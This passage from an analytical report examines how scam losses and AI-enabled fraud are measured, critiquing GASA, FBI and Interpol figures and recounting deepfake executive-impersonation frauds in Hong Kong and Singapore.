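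Trimming protects the estimate against invented losses and misplaced decimal points, but it also removes people who really lost their savings. Romance baiting, a major concern for Interpol, produces many such victims, so the trimmed total could easily be too low.

GASA's national figures do not look very stable. The average victim lost $2,885 in Austria and $153 in Sweden. A 19-fold difference is hard to believe, even if fraudsters may well take more from each victim in Austria. Estimated losses came to 11.3 per cent of GDP in Nigeria and more than 10 per cent in Kenya, where GASA's estimate a year earlier was 3.6 per cent.

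### Who counts as a victim

The other input to the calculation, the share of people who lost money, also has a problem. GASA listed twelve types of scam and asked respondents which they had experienced. Among victims, 54 per cent chose shopping scams, 48 per cent investment scams and, at the low end, 31 per cent blackmail. The twelve percentages add up to 491, so the average victim had apparently experienced nearly five types of scam in one year.

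Just as surprisingly, 34 per cent of victims selected the romance or relationship scam, which GASA defined as giving money or personal information to someone who posed as a relative, friend, caregiver or romantic interest. If those answers are accurate, about one adult in five did that within a year. It seems more likely that many respondents ticked scams that someone had tried on them without success, or clicked through the list without reading the definitions.

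Mistakes like these inflate the results because people who haven't lost money greatly outnumber those who have. If 6 people in 100 lost money and one in ten of the other 94 mistakenly says they did, the survey will find about 15 victims.

An independent American survey supports the same conclusion. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a study with the non-profit Stop Scams Alliance, found that 6 per cent of more than 5,100 adults had been victims of a financial scam in 2025. Gallup estimated 15 million victims and losses of $68 billion.

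Gallup's total is close to GASA's $64.8 billion, but the inputs are very different. GASA found 59.6 million victims, who lost about $1,100 each. Gallup found a quarter as many, who lost about $4,500 each, and the two differences happen to cancel. Both surveys could be right on their own terms, because they covered different periods and asked different questions, and GASA's trimming would have lowered its average. But it would be a mistake to treat the matching totals as two measurements of the same thing. They do make it a bit more plausible that American consumers lose tens of billions of dollars a year, rather than a few billion or several hundred billion.

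### The fall from $1.03 trillion

The $442 billion estimate was 57 per cent lower than the previous year's. In *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and Feedzai had put the world's losses at $1.03 trillion, based on a survey of 58,329 people. GASA's managing director, Jorij Abraham, said then that "very little has changed in the last 12 months". GASA announced the next year's report, with its lower estimate, under the headline "Global Scams on the Rise".

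Eric Priezkalns, a former telecoms risk manager who publishes a trade site on fraud in communications networks, questioned the reported fall in losses in Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*. He argued that a politician or an industry group would readily take credit for a fall of 10 per cent, but hardly anyone was mentioning this one. He concluded that the data should be ignored until someone had worked out what was wrong with them. In his view, an organisation that doesn't explain such a change can't be trusted to explain other trends in crime. He also objected to a policy survey produced with Feedzai, whose valuation depends on how much fraud people expect its software to prevent.

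There was some explanation, contrary to what he says, but it is on page 70, where GASA lists several changes to its methodology. Earlier reports extrapolated to the whole world's population, while the new estimate covers only 42 markets. Opinium introduced quotas for age, gender and region, and GASA removed extreme amounts. GASA warned readers to treat comparisons with earlier years "with caution", but did not work out how much each change contributed to the fall. It could have done so, at least for the extreme amounts, by applying the new rules to the old answers.

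The average loss per American victim fell 69 per cent between the two reports, from $3,520 to $1,087. Leaving other countries out of the total can't have caused that drop. The trimming, the new sample or both must have had a large effect, unless American victims really did lose that much less than the year before.

The wish for alarming numbers that Priezkalns suspects would explain why the trillion-dollar figure was in the headline and the $442 billion wasn't. It doesn't explain why GASA changed its method in a way that cut its best-known number by more than half, then tightened the method again in 2026.

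Even after the change, SAS, a software company that sells fraud detection to banks, based its *US$1 trillion and counting* on the older figure. The 2025 survey produced a higher figure for New Zealand than the previous year's, and the online safety charity Netsafe compared the two despite GASA's warning. In *New Zealand's Scam Epidemic* (2025), Netsafe announced that losses had risen by 30 per cent, from NZ$2.3 billion to a record NZ$3 billion.

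### The 2026 surveys

GASA's second revision dealt mainly with who counts as a victim. Respondents now say first whether they encountered a scam, then choose its type from a detailed list, then say whether they interacted with the scammer, and finally say whether they lost money as a result. Those who lost money choose a range and then give the exact amount. If that amount would have been in the top half of the losses reported in 2025, they have to confirm or correct it. GASA deletes answers that contradict each other. It also deletes losses larger than the household's annual income, unless the respondent reports going into debt or gives a credible explanation.

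These checks are sensible, but they mostly catch overstated losses. Respondents are asked to look again if they type an extra zero, but probably not if they leave one out. GASA itself called the new estimates more conservative.

As a result, New Zealand's estimated losses fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026). The publisher labels the article as written by AI, but its arithmetic is correct. The share of adults who had encountered a scam rose only from 82 to 83 per cent, while the share who had lost money fell from 23 to 8 per cent and the average loss halved.

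| Survey | Share who lost money | Average loss | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GASA 2025 | 22% | $1,087 | $64.8 billion |
| United States, Gallup 2026 | 6% | about $4,500 | $68 billion |
| New Zealand, GASA 2025 | 23% | NZ$3,352 | NZ$3.0 billion |
| New Zealand, GASA 2026 | 8% | NZ$1,623 | NZ$503.5 million |
| France, GASA 2026 | 5% | €1,573 | €4.56 billion |

The New Zealand report also gave a margin of error, which GASA had not printed beside the $442 billion. The New Zealand estimate is based on losses reported by 90 people, and its 95 per cent range runs from NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it reflects how much those 90 losses vary and can't account for rare victims of very large frauds who were not in the sample.

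The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) also reported lower figures for the United States and Asia than it had before. In its *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), 9 per cent of 3,110 adults had lost money or data, against the 22 per cent who had lost money in the previous survey. The new figure is much closer to Gallup's 6 per cent. Across 13 Asian markets, 9 per cent of 17,460 adults had lost money, or had lost personal information that led to a financial loss. GASA estimated losses in those markets at $136.5 billion. Its earlier estimate for Asia, in *New GASA Report Estimates $688 Billion in Scam Losses Across Asia*, was five times as high.

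The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime gives a similar figure for a partly overlapping region. It put losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at up to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026).

GASA released its global report for 2026 on 19 November, this time with Outseer, another company that sells fraud prevention. The survey was larger, covering 58,900 adults in 42 markets. Of these, 35 per cent had interacted with a scammer, 9 per cent had lost money and 3 per cent had reported a scam to the authorities. GASA gives no total for losses in its summary.

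Sources differ on how many people had encountered a scam. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) puts the share at 75 per cent in its summary, but the headline of its press release, *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), has "Nearly Two in Three", and the Turkish news site A24 gives 64 per cent in *Küresel Dolandırıcılık Raporu* (2026). The gap may exist because only one of the figures weights countries by population.

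The drop in the share of victims from 23 to 9 per cent casts doubt on the $442 billion estimate. If nothing else had changed, it would reduce the total to about $173 billion. This is only a rough indication, because the average loss changed too and the shares differ widely between countries. Interpol published its assessment in March 2026. By May, GASA had replaced the method behind the figure with one that it considers more reliable and that has so far given much lower results. Neither the new results nor the 2025 results mean that fraud fell by more than half.

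### Surveys that ask about trends and AI

Interpol also cites the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* as evidence that fraud is spreading. The Forum surveyed business leaders and security specialists, not a sample of the public. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent reported an increase in cyber-enabled fraud and phishing, and 73 per cent said that they or someone in their network had been affected by such fraud in 2025.

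The second figure is compatible with GASA's 9 per cent. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of losing money in a year, a respondent who knows 13 other people well enough to hear about it has a 73 per cent chance of answering yes. This assumes that the risks are independent, which isn't quite true of colleagues and relatives. A question about one's whole network will produce a high number for almost any common misfortune. The 77 per cent figure reflects respondents' opinions about a trend they had spent the year reading about.

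*After the scam* (2026), by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), is based on a survey of 21,000 adults that asked directly about AI. LSEG sells identity checks and other fraud controls. One in nine respondents had lost money to fraud within two years, again far below GASA's 23 per cent in one year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 22 per cent had come across an AI-generated image in the past twelve months and 21 per cent an AI chat posing as a bank, retailer or support service. Twenty per cent had seen a deepfake video of a known person asking them to do something.

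In the LSEG survey, 21 per cent believed they had heard a cloned voice imitating a relative or colleague who needed help at once. To make such a call, a criminal needs a recording of the right person and some idea of whom that person would call. One adult in five may have received one within a year, but there are simpler explanations. Criminals have long telephoned people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, using only a bad line and some crying. Someone who received a call like that in 2025, after two years of news about voice cloning, could easily conclude that the voice was cloned.

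Victims can reliably report that they lost money, roughly how much, and whether the contact came by telephone, email or video, but they usually can't tell what software the fraudster used. They probably recognise mostly poor deepfakes, and may never find out that a good one fooled them. AI-written text is even harder to identify, because a fluent message from a language model looks the same as one from a person. Like the scam reports that TRM Labs counted, victims' answers can overstate or understate the use of AI, and nobody knows which error is larger.

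In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2024 survey, 31 per cent of respondents were uncertain whether AI was used in the scams they encountered. Most of the other respondents probably could not have known for certain either.

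## Police records, complaints and forecasts

Nobody scales police records up to a whole population, so a false claim of $50,000 adds $50,000 to the total, not $10 billion. But the records omit unreported frauds, which are probably the majority. A reported fraud is counted as AI-enabled only if somebody noticed the AI, mentioned it, and had a place on the form to record it.

### What the FBI counts

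The FBI, the main US federal police agency, has run a complaints website called the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) since May 2000. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people and companies filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before.

A complaint is the victim's own account, and the FBI counts it whether or not an investigation follows. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign each one a single crime type and may adjust the reported loss. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but it may still count two complaints from the same person separately.

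Fraud accounts for 85 per cent of the losses, or $17.7 billion. The rest comes from other crimes such as data breaches and ransomware. Interpol gave $16.6 billion as American losses "due to fraud" in 2024, but that was the IC3 total for all crimes. It used the 2024 figure because the new one wasn't out yet. The FBI released its report on 6 April 2026, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy, three weeks after Interpol published its assessment.

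The Federal Trade Commission keeps a second large database of complaints in the United States. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that investment scams were the costliest category there too, at $7.9 billion in 2025, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion. Adding the two figures could count some losses twice, because a victim may complain to both agencies.

IC3 losses have grown about fivefold since 2020, but something other than AI must have started the rise. Losses had already grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. They grew about 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off.

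### The first count of AI-related complaints

IC3's 2025 report is its first with a section on AI, according to the FBI announcement carried in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893,346,472, or 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

A complaint is "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if it doesn't show that the criminal used AI. A complaint from someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program fits this definition. Read literally, the definition also covers a complaint from someone who mentions asking a chatbot whether an investment was genuine. TRM Labs had to remove many reports that mentioned AI in this way from its own count. The category also extends beyond fraud, with 763 complaints of harassment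 or stalking and 95 threats of violence.

The count can also be too low, because it misses victims who didn't recognise the AI or didn't think it worth mentioning. Investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment fraud came to over $8 billion. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It doesn't, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI. The FBI's conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence from the criminals' side, such as seized computers or chat logs.

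The count of AI-related complaints seems to depend partly on who is complaining. Of the complaints from people aged 60 and over, 1.6 per cent were AI-related, compared with 2.4 per cent of the rest. Older victims may be less likely to suspect AI or to mention it. That seems at least as likely as criminals using AI less on older people, since the FBI's own example of voice cloning is the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in distress. Older victims who did mention AI had lost an average of about $112,000.

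The crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868 AI-related complaints, or 40 per cent, without a listed type. Among all IC3 complaints, the share is 24 per cent. The FBI doesn't explain either gap. The AI-related complaints without a listed type account for only about a tenth of AI-related losses.

### Do victims lose more when AI is involved?

The FBI's tables allow a rough comparison that Interpol could not have made in March. The average loss in AI-related complaints was $39,900, about twice the average in other complaints. But investment fraud, which has very high losses, makes up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints. Comparing complaints within the same crime type corrects for this difference in mix.

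| Crime type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, other complaints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $39,900 | $20,300 | 2.0 |
| Investment | $145,100 | $116,800 | 1.2 |
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $122,500 | 1.8 |
| Government impersonation | $27,200 | $24,600 | 1.1 |
| Employment | $18,200 | $14,600 | 1.2 |
| Tech support | $33,900 | $44,800 | 0.8 |
| Confidence and romance | $30,400 | $40,400 | 0.8 |

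In investment fraud, which accounts for 71 per cent of AI-related losses, victims who mentioned AI lost 24 per cent more on average than other victims. In romance and tech support fraud, they lost about a quarter less. The high ratio for business email compromise (BEC) is based on 135 complaints worth $30 million, so two or three large thefts could have produced it.

None of these ratios is close to 4.5, but they don't refute Chainalysis's figure, which measures revenue per criminal operation. If AI lets a gang cheat nine times as many people out of the same amount each, the gang earns nine times as much, but the average loss per complaint doesn't change. The FBI figures give little support to the narrower idea that AI gets more money out of each victim. This agrees with the rough calculation from Chainalysis's own data, in which AI-linked operations and other scams received about the same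 amount per transfer. As in Chainalysis's comparison, though, undetected AI use in the "other" group could make the ratios look smaller than they are.

### The 7.1 multiplier

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to adjust the FBI's total to include unreported fraud. The federation, a consumer advocacy group, starts from a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US government's crime statistics agency, in which about 14 per cent of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. That is one report for about every 7.1 victims. Multiplying the FBI's $20.877 billion by 7.1 gives estimated losses of $148.2 billion, and the same calculation raises the $893 million in AI-related losses to $6.3 billion.

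The federation applies the 14 per cent to dollars lost, but it is a share of victims. The two shares are equal only if people who report have lost the same on average as people who don't. Somebody who loses $40 on a fake pair of shoes is probably less likely to call the police than somebody who loses a pension.

Suppose that 90 victims lose $500 each and 10 lose $50,000 each, for a total of $545,000. If 9 of the small losers and 5 of the large ones report, the reporting rate is 14 per cent, but those 14 people lost $254,500, nearly half of the total. Reported losses must therefore be multiplied by about 2.1 to get the true total. Multiplying them by 7.1, the ratio of victims to reports, gives $1.8 million, more than three times the true total.

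Shame could instead make 7.1 too low, if the people who lose most are the least willing to admit it. The figure could also be too low because the 14 per cent covers reports to law enforcement in general, and a victim who told only the local police won't appear in the FBI's data. But the survey is nine years old, and it asked about financial fraud, whereas the federation multiplies every IC3 loss, including ransomware and the $3 billion that companies and others lost to BEC. A company that has lost several million dollars doesn't decide whether to call the FBI in the way a consumer does.

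The federation calls 7.1 the conservative choice, because other studies have found reporting rates of 4 to 5 per cent, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25. Applied to the FBI's total, those would put American losses between $418 billion and $522 billion, about as much as GASA estimated for 42 countries together. That is a good reason to distrust using the share of victims who report to estimate dollar losses. Without BEC, the federation's estimate for fraud is about $104 billion, roughly 50 per cent more than the $68 billion that Gallup, from its survey, estimated American adults had lost to scams in 2025. A multiplier of about 4.6 would bring the FBI's figure without BEC to Gallup's estimate.

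The federation has a stake in the subject because it is suing Meta over scam advertisements on its platforms, but it states its method openly enough for anyone to repeat the calculation. Its $6.3 billion for AI deserves the least confidence of its figures. The multiplier is meant to add victims who told nobody, but it doesn't account for those who complained without mentioning AI, which is probably the bigger gap in this category. The federation multiplied all the losses by the same number, so AI's share is still 4.3 per cent.

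### Interpol's 55 per cent for Africa

On 3 August 2026, Interpol (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". In the headline, it described AI as "linked to" more than half of them. The FBI's figure was 2.2 per cent of complaints. If the two figures were comparable, AI would be 25 times as common in African cybercrime as in American.

The figure comes from Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*. Interpol sent a questionnaire for the report to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. Coverage was 94 per cent in West Africa but only 56 per cent in East Africa. The answers came from police forces, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities.

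Interpol reports that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity", but this is almost certainly the share of countries that said they saw AI in their cases occasionally or frequently. Interpol breaks the figure down into "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". A single case can't involve AI occasionally, so these words make sense only as answers to a question about how often respondents see AI. The accompanying chart lists the possible answers as frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure. Interpol doesn't print the counts, but the percentages match 17 and 3 countries out of 36.

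That means the African and American figures cannot be compared. If AI turned up in 2 per cent of cases in every African country, all 36 could truthfully answer "occasionally", and the published share would be 100 per cent. The FBI, which received 61 AI-related complaints a day in 2025, could reasonably have ticked "frequently" if Interpol had sent it the same questionnaire.

The African survey also covers all cybercrime, including ransomware and attacks that knock websites offline, not just fraud. Interpol sets no threshold for AI involvement, so a deepfake of a company director and a phishing email polished by a chatbot would both seem to count as involving AI. It calls the 55 per cent "a dramatic increase from previous years" without giving an earlier figure alongside it.

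The respondents may not have been able to judge reliably whether AI was involved. The same survey found that only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and Interpol writes that most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content. Without that knowledge, police may miss a great deal of AI, but they may also see it where there is none, particularly when Interpol is asking about it. Interpol says it checked the survey against data from private companies to "eliminate reporting bias", but those companies supplied data such as counts of malware and infected computers, which can't show what share of police cases involved AI.

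The report is careless about AI elsewhere. It describes an "emerging strain" of ransomware that uses AI to write its own code, but three pages later it says this ransomware is a concept created in academia.

Interpol writes that reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000, driven primarily by AI-facilitated scams and other automated methods. The figure of 87,000 is very close to the 88,000 victims that Interpol gives for a single police operation, Serengeti 2.0, in the summer of 2025. If the totals come mostly from such operations, the increases would mainly reflect the discovery of one investment fraud in Zambia. That case, with 65,000 victims and an estimated $300 million in losses, would account for about three-quarters of the 2025 victims and over 60 per cent of the money.

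News coverage made the 55 per cent claim even stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* opened by stating that "AI-driven cybercrime" made up 55 per cent of all reported digital crime. Interpol is mostly at fault here, because its own press release had already said the same.

Interpol (2026) made a similar error in a June 2026 press release on Asia and the South Pacific, announcing that cybercrime accounted for over 30 per cent of all recorded crime across the region. The text underneath says that more than half of the countries surveyed had reported a share of 30 per cent, which is a different claim. A year earlier, Interpol (2025) had reported a similar African result correctly, writing that two-thirds of member countries "said" cybercrime made up a medium-to-high share of all crimes.

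The 55 per cent figure still shows that police or other authorities in about 20 African countries say they come across AI in cybercrime more than rarely. It doesn't measure how much of African cybercrime depends on AI.

### Notices, Diffusions and cases

The assessment also uses Interpol's own data on Notices and Diffusions, the alerts and requests that police forces send one another. The number related to fraud rose by 54 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Europe had the largest rise, 69 per cent, and the Middle East and North Africa the smallest, 17 per cent.

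Interpol interprets this rise in two ways. The key findings present it as police "collaborating more effectively against financial fraud", while eight pages later it is further evidence of "the global scale of the crisis". The rise alone doesn't show which reading is right, because a country sends more alerts if it has more fraudsters to look for, but also if it hires more fraud investigators, learns to use Interpol's system or breaks up one gang and goes after thirty of its members. Similarly, the 17 per cent rise in the Middle East and North Africa may reflect slow growth in fraud there or police being busy with other work.

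According to a footnote, Interpol counted all "valid" Notices and Diffusions published in either year under its codes for banking or financial fraud and commercial fraud. The footnote doesn't define "valid". If it means still in force on the day of the count, the method would produce some of the increase, because alerts from 2024 had more time to lapse or be withdrawn, for example after an arrest. If police had published 1,000 alerts in each year, then withdrawn 200 of the older ones and 50 of the newer ones before the count, Interpol would find 800 and 950, a rise of 19 per cent even though the number published was the same.

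Interpol gives percentages but no totals, so a reader can't tell whether the 54 per cent increase is hundreds of alerts or many thousands. It also says in its key findings that European countries issued the majority of the alerts, but gives their share as 38 per cent in the body of the assessment.

Interpol's financial crime centre supported more than 1,500 fraud cases over the two years, in which victims had reported losing $1.1 billion. That is about 3 per cent of the losses people reported to the FBI in the same period. The cases are unusually large, with an average loss of roughly $730,000, compared with $20,700 for an IC3 complaint. Police tend to involve Interpol when a lot of money has crossed a border and there is still some hope of intercepting it. In July 2024, for instance, a company in Singapore wired $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste, and Interpol helped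 the two countries intercept most of it.

This filter probably explains why BEC is the fraud that police most often bring to Interpol. In the FBI's data, it makes up 2.5 per cent of complaints but 15 per cent of losses. Interpol's caseload therefore overstates how often the victims of fraud are companies.

Neither series includes data on AI use. Interpol selected the alerts by type of offence and doesn't report how many of the 1,500 cases involved AI, although its investigators would be better placed than most to find out.

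### The forecast

Interpol expects fraud to "escalate significantly" over the next three to five years and rates the global risk as high. To reach this assessment, it asked member countries whether they expected fraud within their borders to cease to exist, diminish significantly, diminish slightly, stabilise, increase, or increase significantly. They also rated the harm they expected, from none to severe, in five areas: the economy, society, health, governance and security. Interpol combined the answers using what it calls a weighted analytical methodology.

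| Region | Rise in Notices and Diffusions | Overall risk | Expected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69% | High | Escalation |
| Africa | 60% | High | Significant escalation |
| Asia and the Pacific | 47% | Moderate | Increase |
| Americas and the Caribbean | 40% | Moderate | Increase |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17% | Moderate | Stabilisation |
| World | 54% | High | Significant escalation |

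Three of the five regions were rated moderate, and only Africa expected a significant escalation, yet the global risk is rated high and expected to escalate significantly. An average normally falls between the extremes, but a weighted one can land in the top band if the weights favour the most worried countries, or if a small difference in score tips the result into the next band. Interpol published neither the weights nor the number of countries that replied, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether a slightly different formula would have made the global risk moderate.

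Asia and the Pacific received a moderate rating, even though Interpol describes Southeast Asia as a centre of the scam industry. The question was about future trends and harm within each country, and many of the scam centres' victims live elsewhere, so a government can host a large fraud industry and still expect only moderate harm to its own people.

In the key findings, Interpol says it expects the escalation "mainly due to increased availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry". The questions Interpol describes were about the direction of fraud and the harm it would do, not about causes. Some countries may have volunteered AI as a reason, but as published, the explanation looks like Interpol's own and not a result of the exercise.

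The two regions rated high are also the two where Notices and Diffusions rose most, and the region forecast to stabilise had the smallest rise. These indicators do little to confirm each other, because the same police forces sent the alerts and presumably supplied or informed many of the forecasts. An officer whose fraud caseload has just jumped will naturally expect further increases. Fraud units also compete for staff and money, which gives them a reason not to predict that the problem will go away.

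Judgements like these can still be useful. Police see new methods before statisticians do, and a government deciding where to send trainers would want to know that African and European forces are the most worried. But the forecast doesn't give a probability or a size. Because "high" isn't tied to a specific outcome, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether it was right. Countries could instead have given probabilities for specific outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance that their reported losses would double by 2029, and Interpol could then check how accurate each country's forecasts were.

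Predicting that fraud will increase also takes little expertise when reported losses in the United States have risen every year since 2020. The forecast from the Middle East and North Africa is more interesting, because members there expect fraud to level off even though Interpol reports new scam centres in the region and says rapid digitalisation has made it an attractive target. Interpol doesn't explain why they expect this.

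## Cases of cloned executive voices in Asia-Pacific

Most of the business email compromise cases that countries report to Interpol come from Europe and from Asia and the Pacific. Interpol wrote that in high-value cases in Asia and the Pacific, criminals now use deepfake audio to imitate a chief executive or chief financial officer "during real-time phone calls", which gets them past the usual checks. It didn't cite a specific case, the number of cases or the amount lost.

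Police in Hong Kong and Singapore have described several frauds with fake executives in detail, from the first message to the last payment. Their accounts support part of Interpol's claim, because they show that criminals in the region have used deepfakes of executives to get large transfers approved. The deepfakes appeared in video meetings, however, and in both Hong Kong cases police believe the executive on the screen was a recording.

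### An email with one wrong character

The BEC case that Interpol featured for the region, the $42.3 million transfer from Singapore to Timor-Leste, involved no cloned voice. On 15 July 2024, the Singapore commodity trader received an email, apparently from a supplier, asking it to send a pending payment to a new bank account, according to Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024). The sender's address differed from the supplier's by one character. The firm paid four days later and discovered the fraud only when the real supplier complained about not being paid, according to The Record's *Singapore police wrest back $41 million stolen from commodities firm*.

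The firm went to the police on 23 July. Singapore contacted Timor-Leste through Interpol's stop-payment system, and Timor-Leste's financial intelligence unit froze $39.3 million, according to the Egmont Group, an association of these units. The authorities later recovered another $2 million, which left about $1 million missing.

The firm was already due to pay this supplier, so only the account was new. Nobody seems to have confirmed the change by calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

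### Two recorded meetings in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email purportedly from the chief financial officer at head office. It invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message, according to *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong government to a legislator in June 2024 that does not name the company.

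The fake chief financial officer spent most of the meeting telling the employee to move money to various accounts, and then left in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), an average of about $1.7 million each.

Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office in Britain. Police received the report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), after all 15 transfers had gone through. The government did not mention any recovered money in its reply five months later.

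Arup told Fortune that the criminals had used "fake voices and images" and had not compromised any of its internal systems. Police concluded that the fraudsters had downloaded public video and audio of the real officer and used them to generate the meeting in advance. In its reply, the government did not describe the forensic work behind that conclusion, but said that because the meeting was a recording, there was "actually no interaction" between the employee and the fraudster during it.

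This makes the technology look less impressive and the planning more so. A recording can't answer questions, so the fraudsters needed a meeting in which nobody would ask any. A senior officer who gives orders and then has to rush off is believable enough. But The Standard reports that the scammers also held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff, which are hard to explain with a recording unless they were just as one-sided.

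The second case, four months later, was much smaller. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer at its British head office. In a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, the impostor told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million (about $510,000) to a local account. Police again believed that the fraudster had altered public videos and played them in the meeting. The government doesn't say how the company discovered the fraud or whether it recovered any money.

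These were two of the three deepfake fraud cases that Hong Kong police had recorded since they began counting them separately in 2023. In the third, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024, when police received one case. The study may have counted attempts that nobody reported to the police, in which case its figure doesn't show that ten times as many companies lost money.

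### The finance director in Singapore

On 12 March 2025, the Singapore Police Force (2025), the country's central bank and its cyber security agency issued a joint warning about scams involving digital manipulation. It included an annex on how to spot manipulated audio and video. Twelve days later, a scammer contacted the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes the fraud day by day:

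| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | A WhatsApp message from a fake chief financial officer invites the director to a video conference on 26 March about restructuring the regional business. A fake lawyer phones, stresses secrecy and gets the director to sign a non-disclosure agreement. |
| 25 March | The scammers bring the conference forward to that day. On Zoom, the director sees deepfakes of the chief executive and others. |
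| 26 March | The director sends over $499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. |
| 27 March | The scammers ask for another $1.4 million. The director becomes suspicious and alerts HSBC, which notifies the police. |
| 28 March | Hong Kong police block over $494,000 that has already reached accounts there. Singapore police seize the remaining $5,000 or so. |

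The company had a good chance of getting nearly everything back because the director raised the alarm a day after paying. The second demand, almost three times the first, was a separate failed attempt. The police statement doesn't explain exactly why the director doubted it, but its size and timing may have been enough.

Each impostor made the others more believable. The fake finance chief introduced the lawyer, who explained why the deal was secret, and the fake chief executive confirmed the deal on screen. Only the executives needed convincing faces and voices. Any confident voice would do for the lawyer, whom the director had probably never spoken to.

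Again, nobody independent confirmed the payment. The director's contact with everyone who vouched for it began with the first WhatsApp message, and the non-disclosure agreement discouraged the director from asking anybody else. Using a local company account probably helped the fraudsters too. Interpol notes in its chapter on Europe that BEC fraudsters increasingly use accounts in the victim's own country because these are less likely to trigger warnings about international transfers.

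Police say the executives were deepfakes but don't explain how they established this. They also don't say whether the images on Zoom could respond to the director or were recordings, as in the Hong Kong case.

### A fake prime minister and a father's voice

In 2026, scammers in Singapore used much the same method to impersonate politicians. According to Malay Mail (2026), the victim first received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, who told him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, and then an email from a fraudulent address. The Singapore news site Mothership (2026) reported that the Zoom meeting featured deepfakes of Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam and others, and supposedly included Canada's foreign minister. The meeting was about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

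The scammers asked for urgent funding and promised that the government would repay it within 15 days. The victim sent at least S$4.9 million ($3.8 million) to a corporate account in several transfers, according to Caproasia, a financial news site. Police said the scammers seemed to target business professionals who had dealt with government officials, Fintech News Singapore reported.

The evidence of AI is better here than in the 2025 case. According to the South China Morning Post, police obtained footage of the meeting, so they could examine the fake itself and didn't have to rely on the victim's memory. They said the scammers had used deepfake technology to manipulate parts of the meeting, so other parts may have been genuine footage. Everhem's *Why You Would Have Fallen For The S$4.9 Million Singapore Deepfake Zoom*, a blog post and a much weaker source, adds that the victim discovered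 the fraud days later by contacting the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

A Hong Kong case from July 2026 involved the voice of a relative, not an executive. A fraudster stole a man's WhatsApp account and used it to send his child voice messages asking for HK$1 million for a friend, then another HK$2 million, and then more under various excuses. The victim lost over HK$10 million (about $1.3 million) and learned of the fraud only when police contacted them, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026).

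The voice and manner of speaking seemed extremely similar to the father's. Police warned that fraudsters may use AI to fake the voices of people close to a victim, but did not say they had established that this happened here. The messages also came from the father's real account, which would have made even a mediocre imitation more convincing. Police had received more than 150 reports of fraud through stolen WhatsApp accounts in two weeks.

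### Cloned voices on the telephone

The phone calls that Interpol describes are easier to find outside the region. In an early case, a caller imitated the chief executive of a European company and told the head of its British division to send £220,000 urgently to a "Hungarian supplier". The scammers tried twice more, but by then the division's head was suspicious and refused, according to the Queensland Government's *Deepfake scams*. (It dates the case to 2017, probably two years too early.)

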